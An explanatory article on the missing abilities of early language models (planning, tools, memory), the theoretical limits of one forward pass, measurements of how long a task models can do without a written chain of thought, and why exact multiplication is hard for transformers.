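# Extending language models with planning, tools and memory, and their weakness at exact arithmetic

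## What were language models missing, and what was expected to supply it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and since a good answer is also a likely continuation of a question, the trained network can answer questions, write computer programs and summarise documents. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought such models to a wide public in November 2022. Users soon found that ChatGPT and its first successors had uneven abilities. A model could explain a mathematical proof and then get a multiplication wrong, it made mistakes in puzzles that take five moves, and it began each new conversation with no knowledge of the last one. Developers have since trained larger models, but they have also given existing models procedures for planning, outside programs that do part of a task, and stores of information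 that outlast a conversation. Many people who worked on AI or wrote about it in 2023 expected such additions because they could see from the failures what the models lacked.

In his March 2024 New Yorker article *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, Cal Newport recounts a 2023 talk at MIT by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research. Bubeck's team had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to change exactly one number on the left side of 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 so that the total became 106. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer.

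The left side has to grow by 14. Adding 1 to the 7 raises the total by 4, and adding 1 to either 8 raises it by 8, but 14 is not a multiple of 4 or 8. Adding 1 to the 4 raises the total by 7, so adding 2 raises it by 14, and the 4 becomes a 6. Bubeck described solving it in much the same way, by seeing the seven, noticing that fourteen is twice seven, and knowing which number to change. The puzzle takes correct arithmetic, looking ahead to what each change would do, and remembering the 14 during the search. The model that failed dates from early 2023 and worked without tools, and the leading models of 2026 have no trouble with a sum of this size.

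### How a model produces an answer

Software splits text into tokens before a language model receives it. Tokens are words or parts of words or numbers, and they are all the model reads and writes. How it processes them depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. *Process vs. Product*, a 2023 essay by the software engineer Steve Newman, explains training with an example. The network starts with random weights, so it might complete "The capital of France is" with "toaster". The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely, and repeats the process trillions of times with other texts. After training, the weights stay fixed, whatever a user types.

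A language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. A pass does a limited amount of computation, and a difficult token gets no more of it than an easy one. Computer scientists have worked out formal bounds on what a single pass can compute. To produce the next token, the model runs again with the token it has just written added to the input. The input can grow only until it fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The instructions, the conversation and the model's own output all have to fit in this window.

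A model's output is fed back to it as input, so it can use its own text as scratch paper. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. If GPT-4 had first written "106 − 92 = 14", it could have read the 14 in every later pass. A model that starts with the corrected equation has to choose the new number before it has written any intermediate steps.

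A language model can pass some work to other programs through tool calls. A tool call is output that the surrounding software runs as a request to a program, returning the result to the model as text. Newman found that GPT-4 failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten attempts. With a calculator as a tool, the model only has to write the request, and the calculator returns 19,633,679 for the model to use in its next step. The surrounding software is called the harness, though many authors call it a scaffold. It determines which tools the model has, what text it sees at each step and what is kept from one step to the next.

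In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights towards behaviour that scores well. Newman's example is AlphaGo, AI company DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, then played thousands of games against itself, where moves counted as good if they led to victory. The method needs a way to score behaviour, but no record of how a person would do the task.

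### When an improvement is in view

An improvement is in view when people already know how to make it but still have to build it, train a model to use it and get it to work reliably. A calculator for language models was in view in this sense in 2023. Calculators had long existed, ordinary software could recognise a request in a model's output, and developers had already begun training models to write such requests.

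Scaling is a different route, which means using more training text, more parameters (weights) and more computation to train the model. Planned Obsolescence's *scale schlep and systems*, a blog post that Kelsey Piper helped to draft, distinguished scaling models up from the "schlep", or tedious work, of turning them into usable systems, and expected rapid improvement in both. Someone who forecasts gains from scaling extends a trend and hopes that a given skill will appear along with the rest. An addition such as a tool or memory is designed to address a particular failure, so it is possible to say beforehand what should improve.

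The border between them is less clear than the terms suggest. A new harness doesn't change the model's weights, but reinforcement learning does, and it can use a great deal of computation even when its purpose is to teach a model to call a calculator or write out its steps. Any estimate of how much of the total gain came from additions therefore depends on whether such training counts as an addition.

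### The expectations of 2023 and 2024

One diagnosis was that a single forward pass has room to look up a stored fact or apply a rule of thumb, but little room to follow a procedure, much as most people know their times tables by heart but need paper for long division. Two remedies were available in 2023. A harness could have the model draw up a plan, give each stage to a separate run of the model, and let it execute code along the way. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular kind of task, could improve performance wherever someone could measure success. If this diagnosis is right, a model that must answer at once should keep failing to find the remainder when one number of several hundred digits is divided by another, even as it becomes much better at other things. It should succeed once it can run code.

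Newman quotes a 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected a good deal more from larger models, but that "one or two innovations, a handful of innovations" were probably missing. He mentioned factuality and robustness, then planning, reasoning and memory.

Early in 2024 Demis Hassabis was more definite about planning. In the podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that it was very promising to put a tree search, which explores possible moves and their consequences, on top of a language model. He said his company was working on this, following the approach of AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and other games. The language model would supply a picture of the world, and the search would use it to find a way to a goal. With a better picture, the search needs to examine fewer possibilities. Hassabis roughly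 estimated that for each decision a traditional chess engine may examine millions of possible moves, AlphaZero tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster a few hundred moves. The obstacle he described was defining the goal. A game's rules determine who has won, but for a real-world task somebody must first define success, which can be much harder. Researchers therefore knew how to search, but for most tasks they did not yet know what the search should aim at.

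In a later interview with the newsletter Big Technology, Hassabis still leaned towards thinking that one or two more breakthroughs were needed. He listed continual learning (learning that continues after training), better memory, context windows that keep only what matters, and better long-term planning, much the same items as before. His forecast is hard to score because nobody has defined how large an advance must be to count as a breakthrough.

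Newport's forecast is easier to test. Besides Bubeck's equation, he cited several other GPT-4 failures. The model failed a five-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Asked for a poem whose last line repeated the first in reverse, it opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which made the last line "Crowd the across voice his heard I". In a paper for a December 2023 conference, GPT-4 did best of several models on everyday planning tasks, such as stacking coloured blocks in a set order, but its success rate was 12 per cent. Newport concluded that neither larger models nor different training could fix these failures.

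Newport based this claim on the architecture of language models. In the newsletter that announced the article, he described them as static and feedforward, meaning that the input goes through once, from first layer to last, with no chance to go back or try something else. A reader replied that this is true only for a single token. Each token joins the input for the next pass, which creates a loop, so a model can be asked to write a plan and then follow it. The reader added that a harness could give the model functions for storing a plan, or for deleting its latest words and starting again from an earlier point. The reply is right about the mechanism, so the architecture doesn't show that no language model could ever plan. Whether a model will use the loop well remains to be tested. Newport's claim is wrong if a model of the same general design, with different training and no outside planner,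 learns to solve puzzles like these dependably. He did expect progress from joining language models to separate programs that can simulate the future, and he thought such combinations mattered more than the size of any one model.

Memory looked harder to supply. In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Newman examined where a 2023 system could keep information (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI at a human level in every area). The weights hold general knowledge but cannot take in anything new. The context window takes in everything, but the model cannot edit or remove any of it. A vector database, which stores passages of text and retrieves those closest in meaning to a query, can hold far more, but the model cannot reorganise its contents. Newman gives the example of a to-do list in a chatbot that saves its whole history. The database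 permanently keeps both the note to do a task and the later note that it is done, and these notes pile up until the list of open items is impossible to recover.

The fourth place was an ordinary database, reached through tool calls. Newman granted that this could work in principle, since the model could add and change entries. But the model would have to know at every moment which command to issue, and he thought that teaching it to do this in general would take a major advance in training. All four places also shared the problem of choosing which memory to recall. Someone who expects a repairman may recall, unprompted, that the last one had trouble parking, but a search by similarity could just as easily return the last one's name. Newman expected that long-term memory would have to be part of the network's architecture and training, as the attention mechanism (the part of the network that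 picks out the relevant earlier tokens) already was for short-term memory. He thought this would take one or more breakthroughs. His claim is wrong if systems that only save notes outside the model and read them back turn out to sustain long, complicated work.

### Engineering or unsolved research?

In *The Next Token of Progress*, the investors Wang and Xu (2023) optimistically described the roadblocks as openings for innovation rather than signs of a fundamental flaw. Sceptics answered that "planning" and "memory" are names of research problems, and that naming a problem doesn't provide a method for solving it. People plan in nested levels, keep learning throughout their lives and often need only a few examples. In 2023 nobody knew how to make a language model do the same, and nobody could predict when a method would be discovered.

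*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) argued that GPT-4 still could not reliably add or multiply, and that it was "naive" to expect general-purpose language models to plan with any success. According to the paper, some defenders of the models had by then conceded that GPT-4 could not carry out general computation, such as sorting lists or inverting matrices. This limitation matters little where a conventional program can do the job instead, but it matters more in planning, because a planner in the real world has to work with incomplete knowledge and a calculator cannot supply the missing information.

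Newman also argued that training data mostly leaves out the process of doing the work. Schools teach long multiplication as a procedure and have children practise it, whereas a language model is mostly trained on finished products, such as a published novel without its drafts or a working program without the debugging. He doubted that a harness could make up for this by having a model divide a task into steps and handle each one separately, because in serious work the steps change along the way. He thought this was why Auto-GPT, an early harness of that kind, had found little practical use. He proposed training models on the process itself, perhaps separately for each important skill.

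Newman also described how he might be wrong. One possibility was that within a few generations models would be able to talk themselves through a complex problem step by step, perhaps helped by suitable training examples. He was "fairly skeptical" of this. OpenAI's o1-preview came close to that description in 2024. It was among the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) credits it with marked improvements on tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning. In hindsight, Newman's doubt looks too strong. His point that such training would need a way to tell better output from worse holds up better, because in coding and mathematics a program can often check the answer.

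*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026) reports work with Koplow and Poggio on long calculations that differ from the problems models met in training and block the usual shortcuts. Models on their own still lose accuracy as the number of steps grows. When they can write, run and revise code, most of the loss disappears, and even small models begin to rival the leading ones. The weakness that sceptics had pointed to was therefore still present three years later, although this remedy was already conceivable in 2023.

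## How much can a model work out before it writes anything?

In a single forward pass, a late layer's result cannot return to an earlier layer, so before it writes anything, a model can do only the work that fits into one pass through its layers. Computer scientists have proved theoretical limits on this work, and researchers have more recently measured it by making models answer hard questions immediately.

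### Layers and dependent steps

A layer can process all the input tokens at the same time, but the layers have to run in order, because layer 10 needs the results of layer 9. If each step of a task depends on the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can complete in one pass. This limit matters much less for a task that splits into independent parts, since a layer can carry out thousands of small computations in parallel.

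Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated this limit for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They broke the network into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and looked for the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps by this count, since a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. They didn't count layers because one layer contains several operations, some more complicated than others. For the version with 27 billion weights, the result was 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 steps at the maximum length.

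The length of the text hardly matters in this formula, since a text of 131,072 tokens allows only 140 more steps than one of 1,024. The total of 11,662 steps is an upper bound, because a better-designed circuit might compute the same function in fewer. These steps are elementary operations, and a single step of reasoning, such as recalling a fact, presumably takes a great many of them. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token allows another full pass that builds on the last.

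### What the theory rules out

Suppose the input is a list of assignments, "n = 4, k = 9, r = n, t = k, d = r, w = t, h = d", and the task is to find h. A person traces h to d, d to r, r to n, and n to 4. Each of these four lookups must finish before the next can start. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, could do one lookup per layer.

A model could also follow the chain in fewer steps. In one layer, every entry can replace the letter it refers to with whatever that letter refers to, so that h now leads to r, d leads to n, and r leads to 4. In the next layer, h's reference to r is replaced with 4. Each layer doubles the distance covered, so two layers are enough for four lookups and ten for about a thousand. Longer chains still need more layers, but the model has a fixed number. A model that writes out each letter avoids this problem because each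 pass has only one lookup to do.

Theorists study the general case by asking what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input grows without limit. The central result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which proves that circuits in the class TC⁰ can reproduce anything a limited-precision transformer computes in one pass. Limited precision here means that the number of binary digits used for each number inside the network grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

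A TC⁰ circuit consists of gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input's length, but it must stay below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. The longest path from input to output must not grow as the input gets longer. TC⁰ is therefore roughly the class of problems that a large number of processors, working in parallel, can finish in a fixed number of rounds. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input's length. As far as anyone knows, P is much broader than TC⁰, and it includes tracing a chain of references of any length.

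The limits on transformers are conditional because nobody has proved that P contains more than TC⁰, although most computer scientists believe it does. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if some problems in P need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, transformers of this kind cannot solve everything in P. On similar grounds, *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents evidence that a transformer of bounded depth cannot directly determine whether two points in a network are connected, a problem closely related to tracing references. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely held conjectures imply that low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard form of planning in which actions have partly random outcomes, though a conventional program can solve it in polynomial time. Greater precision doesn't seem to remove these limits, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more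 digits than any practical system could use.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal, that transformers can solve all the problems in P, and no others, if they may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. This supports the reply to Newport that a model's own output gives it a loop. The proof again assumes logarithmic precision, along with an idealised form of attention that weighs all the best-matching tokens equally (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

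A very short chain of thought, by contrast, adds nothing in this theory. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that logarithm is about 20. If each step were a single binary digit, there would be about a million possible chains of 20 steps, and a large enough circuit could check them all in parallel and pick the one the transformer would write.

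These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Training may never find those weights, so a problem inside TC⁰ can still be too hard for a real model. A model may also be able to solve a problem outside TC⁰ at the input sizes people use. For example, twenty rounds of doubling would trace a chain of more than a million references, which would not fit into a context window of a million tokens.

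The bound alone explains little about failures at multiplication. A circuit can compute all the single-digit products at once, and threshold gates can then add the columns in a fixed number of rounds, so multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰. Division is too, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites a construction of suitable circuits for it. GPT-4's ten failures to multiply 3523 by 5573 must have other causes, such as how models represent digits and carries. The theorem also doesn't support the forecast that a model answering immediately will keep failing to find the remainder of a division with several hundred digits. Such a failure would result from what real models of limited size have learned.

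### How long a task can a model do in its head?

To find out how much models have learned to work out before writing anything, researchers have adapted a measure originally used for long software projects. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing and research organisation METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. METR lets the models it tests reason in writing and use tools.

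*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors, tests language models without written chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. The three summarise it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. In the main analysis, the answers were short enough that a model needed only a few forward passes.

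The team also needed a human time for each question, which is the average time a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had these times, and for others the team ran small trials with people. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, examples of human times and asked it to estimate the time. They then fitted a curve of success against human time for each model and found the time at which the curve crossed 50%.

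GPT-5.5 reached a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days on average since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Many of the human times were estimates, so the team also measured difficulty without them. They had o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, try each question eight times, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could skip about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and the figure had doubled every 437 days. The trend stayed roughly the same when the team kept only questions with measured human times.

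METR's original trend for software tasks, where models could reason in writing, had a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from reasoning that models write down. The tasks also differ. METR's are software projects and most of these are short questions, so the comparison gives only a rough measure of the effect of writing.

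Ryan Greenblatt's earlier study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, on which Ward and colleagues built, found a similar level for mathematics. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition problems and required it to answer immediately. With each problem stated five times, the model solved about half of those that would take a good secondary-school competitor three to four minutes, which suggests a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Those times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical qualifier for a selective American mathematics competition would need. If the model consistently overestimates how long people take, the horizon is too long by the same factor, but the model's accuracy on the problems is unaffected.

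OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, up from the earlier figure of three minutes, though it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Ward and colleagues had extrapolated to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 (% correct) | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) |
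|---|---:|---:|
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The number of minutes is much less certain than the improvement in accuracy. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten benchmarks, so the fitted curve had too few failures to show where its limit lay. On the short-answer questions alone, the curve gave an implausible 150 minutes. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. A reader asked what justified this assumption and was told that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do many hours of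 work without writing. That is reasonable, but the estimate depends on how many imaginary tasks are added. When the testers left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got about nine minutes. At 80% reliability rather than 50%, the horizon falls to a minute or two.

### Extra tokens without extra steps

Greenblatt also tested whether extra text in the prompt helps a model that writes no reasoning. In one version, he followed the problem with a count from 1 to 300, and the model then had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin had the same effect. Chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

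Filler tokens don't record any of the model's intermediate results, and they are all in the input before the model starts to answer. They therefore give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no more layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that even a polynomial number of such tokens leaves a transformer of fixed depth within TC⁰. Repeating the problem may help in another way. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a problem before it has seen the question at the end. When it reads a second copy, it can use the question to interpret those words. Greenblatt didn't establish which of these mechanisms, if either, was responsible.

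Greenblatt saw larger gains in pure arithmetic. On random expressions with five to seven operations, Opus 4.5 went from 46% to 60% when the expression appeared ten times. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable gain, while older models such as GPT-4 showed none. Repeating the expression raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, but filler lowered it to 32%. Greenblatt left open whether the benefit extends beyond arithmetic, since many of his word problems involve a lot of it. In the later tests with Astra, a count to 500 raised its score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, but made little difference on most of the other benchmarks.

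These gains are small compared with those from a real chain of thought. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same 907 competition problems when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Could the models simply be remembering?

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training can repeat the answer without reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some questions of plain factual recall, so their horizon measures reasoning only imperfectly. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets right without reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. He took this as strong evidence of memorisation and put together his own set from more obscure sources. On that set, accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder, as one would expect if the model had to work them out.

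The random arithmetic is even better evidence. Each expression contains six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, and six such numbers alone allow more than 60 trillion combinations. A model can have memorised at most a tiny fraction of them, so Opus 4.5 must be calculating when it gets nearly half the expressions right. It is also hard to see why a count to 300 would help a model that was only retrieving stored answers.

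Subramani at first suspected from Astra's results that it, too, had trained on the test problems. In an informal test on the forum LessWrong, he tried it on 24 prompts, many of them newly made up. Most required several facts in sequence. One asked the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 30% of the time. Subramani then lengthened the question by describing Belgrade instead of naming it. When he called it the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. When he also replaced the Danube with "the longest river flowing through the birth city of Albert Einstein", it fell to 20%. Sol failed every time on both longer versions.

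All three versions have the same facts and final answer, and differ only in the number of steps needed to reach that answer. Memorising the answer to the whole question is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though the model may have found a shortcut past some of the steps. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These figures are rough, because he ran each prompt only 20 to 50 times and gave no error bars.

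He estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer even the questions that Astra often missed, much less than 15 to 40 minutes. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the number of dependent steps. A problem that takes a person half an hour may contain a lot of work that a network can do in parallel, while a chain of five facts takes a person little time but has to go through the layers in order.

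It is unclear how Astra manages more steps than its predecessors. The technology outlet The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth, which passes the input through the same layers more than once before producing a token. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the reporting. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains the method with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 blocks of layers twice. This gives it the depth of 44 blocks while storing the weights of only 22. He thinks Astra probably does something similar, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Pachocki did say that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

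If so, greater depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Subramani suggests that looping could instead help by giving the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers, which an ordinary network can't reach once the computation has moved past them. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 that fit this idea, in which reusing layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could memorise. He still expects that most of Astra's progress came from better training methods and data.

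## Why is exact arithmetic hard for a language model?

GPT-4 could add well but often failed at multiplication, and the limits on a single forward pass don't explain those failures. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model 100 problems of each type and length. It added pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time, but its accuracy at multiplication was 82% for two-digit numbers, 43% for three digits, 13% for four and 5% for five. A digit of a product depends on many more input digits than a digit of a sum does, and ordinary training often fails to teach a network these dependencies.

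### One product, column by column

One way to organise long multiplication is to work out the answer a column at a time. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that in 1234 × 5678 the digit a₀ is 4 and b₀ is 8. Column k collects every product aᵢ × bⱼ whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i + j = k

The column's total is this sum plus the carry from the column to its right, tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁. The answer's digit is the remainder when the total is divided by 10, tₖ mod 10. The whole-number part of tₖ / 10 is the carry into the next column.

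| Column k | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

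Read from the bottom row up, the digits form 7,006,652. Column 3 adds four products, more than any other column, and the carry into it depends on six more. Adding two numbers involves only two digits per column and a carry of at most 1. Multiplying two four-digit numbers can produce a carry as large as 35, as in 9999 × 9999.

The leading digit depends on all 16 products, because any carry can affect it, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it because the products in the lower columns add little to the answer. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, found that two of Meta's Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. They doubt that the models carried out the multiplication. Rounding to 600 × 400 is enough to get the 2. The last digit is easy because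 it depends on only one product.

Neither shortcut works for a middle digit. The approximate size of the answer doesn't reveal that digit, and the digit changes whenever its column's total changes by 1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that models quickly learn the first and last digits of a product but struggle with the middle ones. In the 2024 version of their paper, which covers factors of three to five digits, accuracy was above 95% at both ends and fell to about 10% in the middle. They conclude that models first learn the simplest shortcuts, which link a few input digits to one output digit, and add more complicated ones later in training.

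The order of writing causes another difficulty. People start from the right because carries move to the left, but a language model normally writes a number in reading order. To give the product of 1234 and 5678, which is 7,006,652, it has to produce the 7 first. A rough estimate gets that digit wrong, since rounding the factors to 1230 and 5680 gives 6,986,400. Changing 1234 to 1232 lowers the product to 6,995,296, so the last digit of a factor can determine the first digit of the answer. A model that writes the answer immediately has to account for these carries before it writes the first digit.

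Reversing the answer, so that the units come first, removes this difficulty, but the model still has to work out the carries from the input because the answer contains only the digits. After writing the 6 for column 2, the model cannot tell from that 6 whether the column's total was 6, 66 or 96.

### How tokens divide a number

A model's tokens often contain more than one digit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a string of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter group at the end, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. The first token of an answer therefore fixes three digits at once. A token's value also depends on how many digits follow it, so 123 stands for 1,230 in 1234 but for 123,000 in 123456.

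*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, examined how splitting numbers into groups of digits affects addition. The researchers asked seven model set-ups to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems for each length. GPT-5 did significantly better when the length was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into groups of three.

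In many wrong answers, the model had added correctly but misaligned the numbers. For example, a model that shifts 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gets 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token. Google's Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to give each digit its own token, usually shifted a number by one place.

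Single-digit tokens don't prevent misalignment, and the models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help with alignment, but that mixing token lengths reduces the benefit. They also cite a 2024 paper by Singh and Strouse, who improved GPT-4's arithmetic by using separators to make it group digits from the right, as people do with commas. The commas in 1,234 and 5,678 both come after the thousands digit, so the groups line up.

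### What ordinary training fails to find

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) removed several of these difficulties, but small networks still failed. They gave each digit its own token and reversed every number, so that the network read and wrote the units first. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right, but no more than about 1% of the whole products. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer network did no better.

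The researchers also tracked the error for each digit during training. The network soon learned columns 0, 1 and 7 (column 7 contains only a carry), and later column 2, but it never learned columns 3 to 6. When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, they found that the network had missed how the earlier input digits affect the middle of the answer.

The researchers trained another two-layer network of the same design with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included the written steps of the multiplication. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of those steps, until the examples contained only the question and the answer. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

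The successful network uses attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism within a layer, to store partial results as it reads and retrieve them later. To write the digit for column 2 of 1234 × 5678, it needs the products 4×6, 3×7 and 2×8. When it reads the 8, heads in the first layer attend to the 2 and the 8. When it reads the 6, one head attends to the 3 and the 7 and another to the 4 and the 6. The outputs of these heads stay in the network's internal state at those positions. When the network has to produce the digit for column 2, heads in the second layer retrieve these outputs from the same positions. They also attend to a position with information about column 1, which the network needs for the carry.

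Bai and colleagues then tried a more direct way of teaching these dependencies. They kept the ordinary training on questions and answers, but also trained the network to predict the total of each column. For 1234 × 5678, these totals are the 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20 and 7 in the table above. Two attention heads in the second layer each had to produce the column total through a simple linear formula. A two-layer network trained this way reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written chain of steps.

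Two kinds of training find weights that solve this task, so two layers have enough expressive power for it. Ordinary training stops improving once the network gets the easy digits right. One plausible reason is that a network gains little from learning only some of the products in a middle column. If it knows three of the four products in column 3, the missing one can still change the digit to almost anything, so training has little to reinforce until the network has learned all the parts.

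The column totals worked because the researchers already knew the algorithm and could identify which intermediate number mattered. They acknowledge that this solution is specific to multiplication. They found that larger networks did no better, but tested only up to 12 layers. They cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning, far above 1%.

Changing how the numbers are written can also make the task learnable. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks on a million products of four-digit numbers, this time with the leading digit first. With the digits written next to each other, the network got 1% of the test products right. With a space between the digits, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% right. These networks wrote no intermediate steps. A small network can therefore largely overcome the handicap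 of writing the leading digit first if the digits are spaced apart.

A network predicts each token at the position just before it. The researchers' explanation is that, without spaces between digits, each digit's position has to represent that digit and also predict the next. A space has no value to represent, so its position is free for working out the next digit. They have not tested this explanation against others, such as the extra room for parallel computation that filler tokens provide, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

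In the spaced networks, the position before each digit holds information about the carry. The internal states there form a ring, and the angle on the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. To check whether the network uses this information, the researchers took the state from a problem where the carry into column 3 was 5 and put it into a problem where that carry was 10. Replacing this one state after the fifth of the six layers made the network give the digit for a carry of 5 in 84% of cases. The paired problems nearly always had the same column sum, so the state might represent the column's total, including the carry, rather than the carry alone.

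All these networks learned only four-digit multiplication, and the ones with spaces had just 4.8 million weights. They show that a transformer can learn to handle carries in its internal states. Such products appear only occasionally in the general text used to train a large model, and that model may have learned something quite different.

### What large models have learned

Researchers who looked inside larger models mostly found collections of rules of thumb. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four general-purpose models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They chose problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to pick the whole answer in one forward pass.

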